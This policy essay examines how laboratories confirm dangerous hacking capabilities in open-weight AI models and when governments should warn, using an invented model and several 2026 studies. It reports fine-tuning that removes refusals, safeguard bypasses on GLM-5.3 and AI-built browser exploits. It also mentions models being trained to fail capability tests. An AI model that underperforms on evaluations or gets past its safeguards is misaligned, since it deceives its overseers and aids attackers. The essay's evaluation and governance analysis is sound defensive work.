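"Six out of ten" means little without the details of the test. Health officials can usually say what counts as a case of cholera because laboratories agree on how to identify the bacteria, but AI capabilities have no such definitions. Gomez and colleagues consider this a more basic problem than the wording of triggers. In their account, triggers depend on definitions and definitions depend on available data, so a gap in either makes the trigger fail.

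A rough definition would be better than none. For attacks on infrastructure, a model might meet the definition if it completes a named test network in at least three out of ten attempts, without human help and after no more than $100,000 of further training. The capability would be "suspected" after one laboratory found this result and "confirmed" after a second laboratory did.

Any such line is somewhat arbitrary. Developers could also train a model to fail the named test, so somebody would have to replace the test network every few months. A definition for biological weapons would be weaker still, because no responsible laboratory will check whether a model's instructions produce a working pathogen. Testers have to use harmless stand-in tasks, such as finding mistakes in ordinary laboratory protocols.

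### What a second laboratory should repeat

A second laboratory can do three different checks:

| What the second laboratory does | What success would establish |
|---|---|
| Runs the Canadian group's retrained copy on the same test | The group measured correctly |
| Retrains the original weights using the group's method | Other people can produce the capability |
| Retrains the original weights without seeing the method | An attacker might find it independently |

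Running the retrained copy takes a day or two, while repeating the training takes about three weeks. The quicker check is enough to support a confidential warning. But the retrained copy is itself a hacking tool, so the group should send it to very few laboratories.

Both laboratories also have to rule out cheating. A model with internet access may look up the solution to an exercise, so testers need to block sites that contain it.

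Evaluators can appear to disagree because they used different tests. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. The British institute ran broader tests and found it months behind. CAISI judged its hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, and the British institute had found the same on its shorter tasks. This is encouraging evidence that two government laboratories can agree. The firms measured a narrower set of skills, on which GLM-5.2 may have caught up. A second laboratory should therefore run the first one's test before its own.

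### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the gpt-oss models in August 2025, it did the same kind of retraining as the Canadian group, on a larger scale. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can train the refusals away. So Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, as dangerous as they could.

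They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. Then they trained it for two domains:

- **Biology.** The model practised with a web browser on specialist questions. It also learned to find errors that the researchers had planted in laboratory protocols with the help of another model.
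- **Cybersecurity.** It practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player has to break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. It had a command line, standard hacking tools and a browser that blocked sites with solutions.

The comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which are open-weight, and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the danger level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

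On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. In external tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about level with o3 on average and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's model with browsing. The cybersecurity training made very little difference. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and none of the models, including o3, got through a simulated network without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles.

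According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model had not reached "High" in either domain. This conclusion contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The study was a serious attempt, and few outsiders could have matched OpenAI's training methods, but the company was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues also list several reasons they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the software around the model was basic. They didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what was already available.

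Their account of why the model failed at hacking is especially relevant to warnings. The model managed its time poorly, used its tools badly and abandoned promising approaches. These are general weaknesses, and better surrounding software might fix some of them after release.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) turns OpenAI's approach into a general rule. It recommends judging an open-weight model by the greatest capability a well-resourced user could extract through further training, and setting a lower danger threshold than for closed models. AISI, by contrast, made no special effort to elicit capabilities in its July tests and acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open models slightly.

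### What a negative test can show

Suppose the second laboratory gets no successes with Lantern. Chance alone could explain this result. If a model truly succeeds in 10% of attempts, there is a 35% chance that ten attempts will all fail. Zero successes in ten attempts is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 26%.

More attempts would reduce that uncertainty, but only for one way of training and running the model. Z.ai built GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on the same underlying model and attributed all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The company deliberately had the model practise finding vulnerabilities, and it scored higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of that skill (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).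 Even accurate tests of GLM-5.2 in July could therefore have failed to show what the same base model would do by August. Z.ai has far more money and expertise than a university group, so its results are closer to a worst case than to what most outsiders could achieve.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, Epoch AI, 2026) reports a real case close to the invented one. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the project cost more than $100,000 in total.

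The same team spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser without success. They caution that this isn't strong evidence of safety, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

A model's refusal isn't a negative result either, because users may be able to bypass its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues also had no trouble with safeguards.

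*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, telling the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous". A negative test can show only that a particular team, with a stated budget and method, failed to show this. That result is useful if the team was good and had a larger budget than most attackers. Every negative report should therefore give the budget, the training method and the number of attempts.

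### When to warn

Canadian officials have one laboratory's result and must choose between warning now and waiting for a second result. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is true, *C* the harm from a false alarm, and *L* the extra harm from waiting if the finding is true, since defenders would start later.

Warning now has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pL*. Warning is cheaper when

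*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so officials should warn even if they think the finding is probably wrong.

At exactly this threshold, ten out of eleven warnings would be false, and recipients would learn to ignore them. *C* therefore rises as false alarms accumulate, and the threshold rises with it. If *C* were 5, the threshold would be a third.

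A public warning has another cost, because it also tells attackers which model to download. If this extra help to attackers costs *A* when the finding is true, the expected cost of a public warning becomes (1 − *p*)*C* + *pA*. The threshold rises to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L* − *A*),

provided that *A* is smaller than *L*. With *A* at 6, it is 1/5, or 0.2. If *A* is as large as *L* or larger, a public warning does no good even when the finding is certain.

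All these numbers are invented, and *L* is the hardest to estimate. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been downloadable from the start. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little sign of disaster. A wave of serious software flaws followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stood by the argument but admitted he was nervous about it. If Lambert is right and *L* is only 2, a public warning with *A* at 6 would do more harm than good. If *L* is 50, the public threshold falls to about 0.02. Officials who agree about the laboratory evidence could still disagree about whether to warn because they expect different amounts of damage.

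*A* depends on who reads the warning. Large intelligence agencies probably test popular models themselves and would learn little from it, but a criminal gang without researchers may learn a lot. If somebody posts a retrained Lantern on a public forum, most of the secret is already public, so *A* is close to zero and officials should warn publicly at once.

A failed replication lowers *p* less than one might expect. Suppose officials start at 0.5, and a second laboratory would reproduce a real capability only 70% of the time, because its elicitation might fall short, and would wrongly confirm a false one 2% of the time. If the laboratory succeeds, *p* rises to 0.97. If it fails, *p* falls only to 0.23, which is still above both thresholds. Two independent failures would lower *p* to just under 0.09. Officials would therefore have reason to keep testing after one failure, and withdrawing the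 warning that day would be a mistake.

### Confidential warning first

At 0.5, a public warning about Lantern is better than silence. But officials could also tell some governments in confidence, which would let defenders start work while giving attackers less help. The first recipients should include the makers of any software the model broke into. Ament and colleagues told Mozilla about a previously unknown Firefox flaw that their latest attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, three days before they published. That fix protected Firefox users from one flaw, but GLM-5.3 can still turn other published fixes into attacks.

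A private head start is useful only if defenders finish before attackers catch up. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this into a model of early access to AI systems. If defenders finish at an average rate *μ* and attackers catch up at an average rate *λ*, the chance that a typical defender finishes first, within a window of length *τ*, is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

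Commey's model leaves out leaks from the chosen recipients. These may be the biggest problem for warnings, so the table adds them to *λ*. It assumes that each government has a 1% chance per month of leaking, and that a leak helps attackers as much as publication would. Water companies need one month on average to protect themselves, attackers would need six months on average to discover the capability on their own, and the window lasts three months.

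| Governments told | Chance of a leak in the first month | Threshold for warning | Chance that a typical defender who has been told finishes first |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 5% | 0.09 | 80% |
| 30 | 26% | 0.11 | 67% |
| 197 | 86% | 0.17 | 32% |

Telling all 197 states bound by the health regulations would be almost the same as publishing, except that small water companies wouldn't hear the news. Telling only five states would keep the secret better but leave nearly every country unprotected, a drawback the table leaves out.

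Long secrecy can also help sophisticated attackers. In Commey's model, restricting access gives them an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do, and the same reasoning applies to warnings. A hostile intelligence service may well retrain Lantern itself, so after the first few weeks, secrecy mostly keeps the warning from organisations that won't, such as a water company in Ghana.

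The procedure therefore starts by notifying about thirty governments that have testing laboratories or large software industries. At the same time, every other government gets a simpler notice that advises taking water companies' control systems offline but doesn't name the model. This compromise has an obvious weakness, since good instructions give clues about the danger, as the encryption warning of December 2026 did. The public warning comes after 30 days, or sooner if the finding leaks or software makers have fixed the flaws. It names Lantern, lists the file hashes and says that modified versions may be affected, but leaves out the training method.

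### Which government must notify

Three governments have some connection to Lantern.

| Government | What it can contribute | Why it might fail to warn |
|---|---|---|
| China, home of the developer | Can question the company about its own tests | May protect the company, and may hear of the finding last |
| Canada, home of the finder | Has the evidence from the first day | May exaggerate a rival's danger, or keep the capability for itself |
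| United States, home of the download site | Can ask the site for download figures and a warning label | Knows nothing about the capability, and copies exist on other sites |

Under the main rule of the health regulations, the duty to notify would probably fall on the developer's state. That state has the most to lose from reporting, and if an anonymous user uploaded the model, its identity may be unknown. The government with jurisdiction over the download site can help, but it can't report what it doesn't know about.

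The duty should therefore fall on the finder's state. This extends Article 9(2) of the regulations, which covers dangers found abroad, but drops its escape clause, "as far as practicable". Canada would have to send the confidential notice within 24 hours of receiving a report that appears to meet both required conditions. Counting from receipt prevents officials from delaying the notice with a long assessment. China would have 24 hours to comment on the draft, and could correct mistakes but not block it. The United States would ask the download site to attach the public warning to Lantern's page.

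If Canada did not act on the report within a week, the university group could take it to any other participating government, with the legal protection that good-faith reporters need.

### Rivals, secrecy and a missing WHO

A government might use this duty to damage a competitor's companies. That would be harder if a laboratory in a third country, such as Brazil, had to confirm the result before any public notice named Lantern. Confirmation would also give China's government less reason to dismiss the finding as Canadian or American propaganda. If the finding leaks before the laboratory has finished, the notice should call it unconfirmed.

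Stopping recipients from exploiting a warning is much harder. Any warning to a country's hospitals may also reach its hackers. Leaving out the training method slows them down, but a capable agency that knows the model and the type of target can probably work out the rest. The agencies best able to do this also need the hint least, which limits the harm. Still, a government that already plans to attack water systems should not be among the first thirty warned.

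Secrecy laws could stop the report from leaving the finder's country. The American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models applied to any foreign person, "whether inside or outside the United States", as Khawam notes. If the finders were American, a similar order covering their retrained copy could stop them from sending the report to Brazil, or even showing it to a foreign colleague in the same building. Legislators could reduce the problem by exempting short notices that contain no weights or method. An intelligence agency that made the discovery could still classify everything. No realistic treaty would prevent this, and the best hope is that someone else finds the same capability in the same public weights.

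No organization receives such notices and chases up replies, as WHO does for disease outbreaks. The closest equivalent is cooperation between government laboratories. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after the model's debut and four days before the deadline for releasing its weights. They could test only a selection of skills, but they worked impressively fast. A larger group could take turns running a duty office that passes on notices and arranges replications. The office would have no authority over China or any other country outside the group, but it could publish that a government hadn't replied.

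China might reply that its own experts had tested Lantern and found nothing. Unlike India and WHO in the dispute over the Gambian syrups, both sides have the same original file. But the convincing evidence is the retrained copy, and sending that to Beijing would give China a working attack tool. The Canadian group could instead invite Chinese experts to design a new test network and watch the retrained model attack it on a computer in Brazil.
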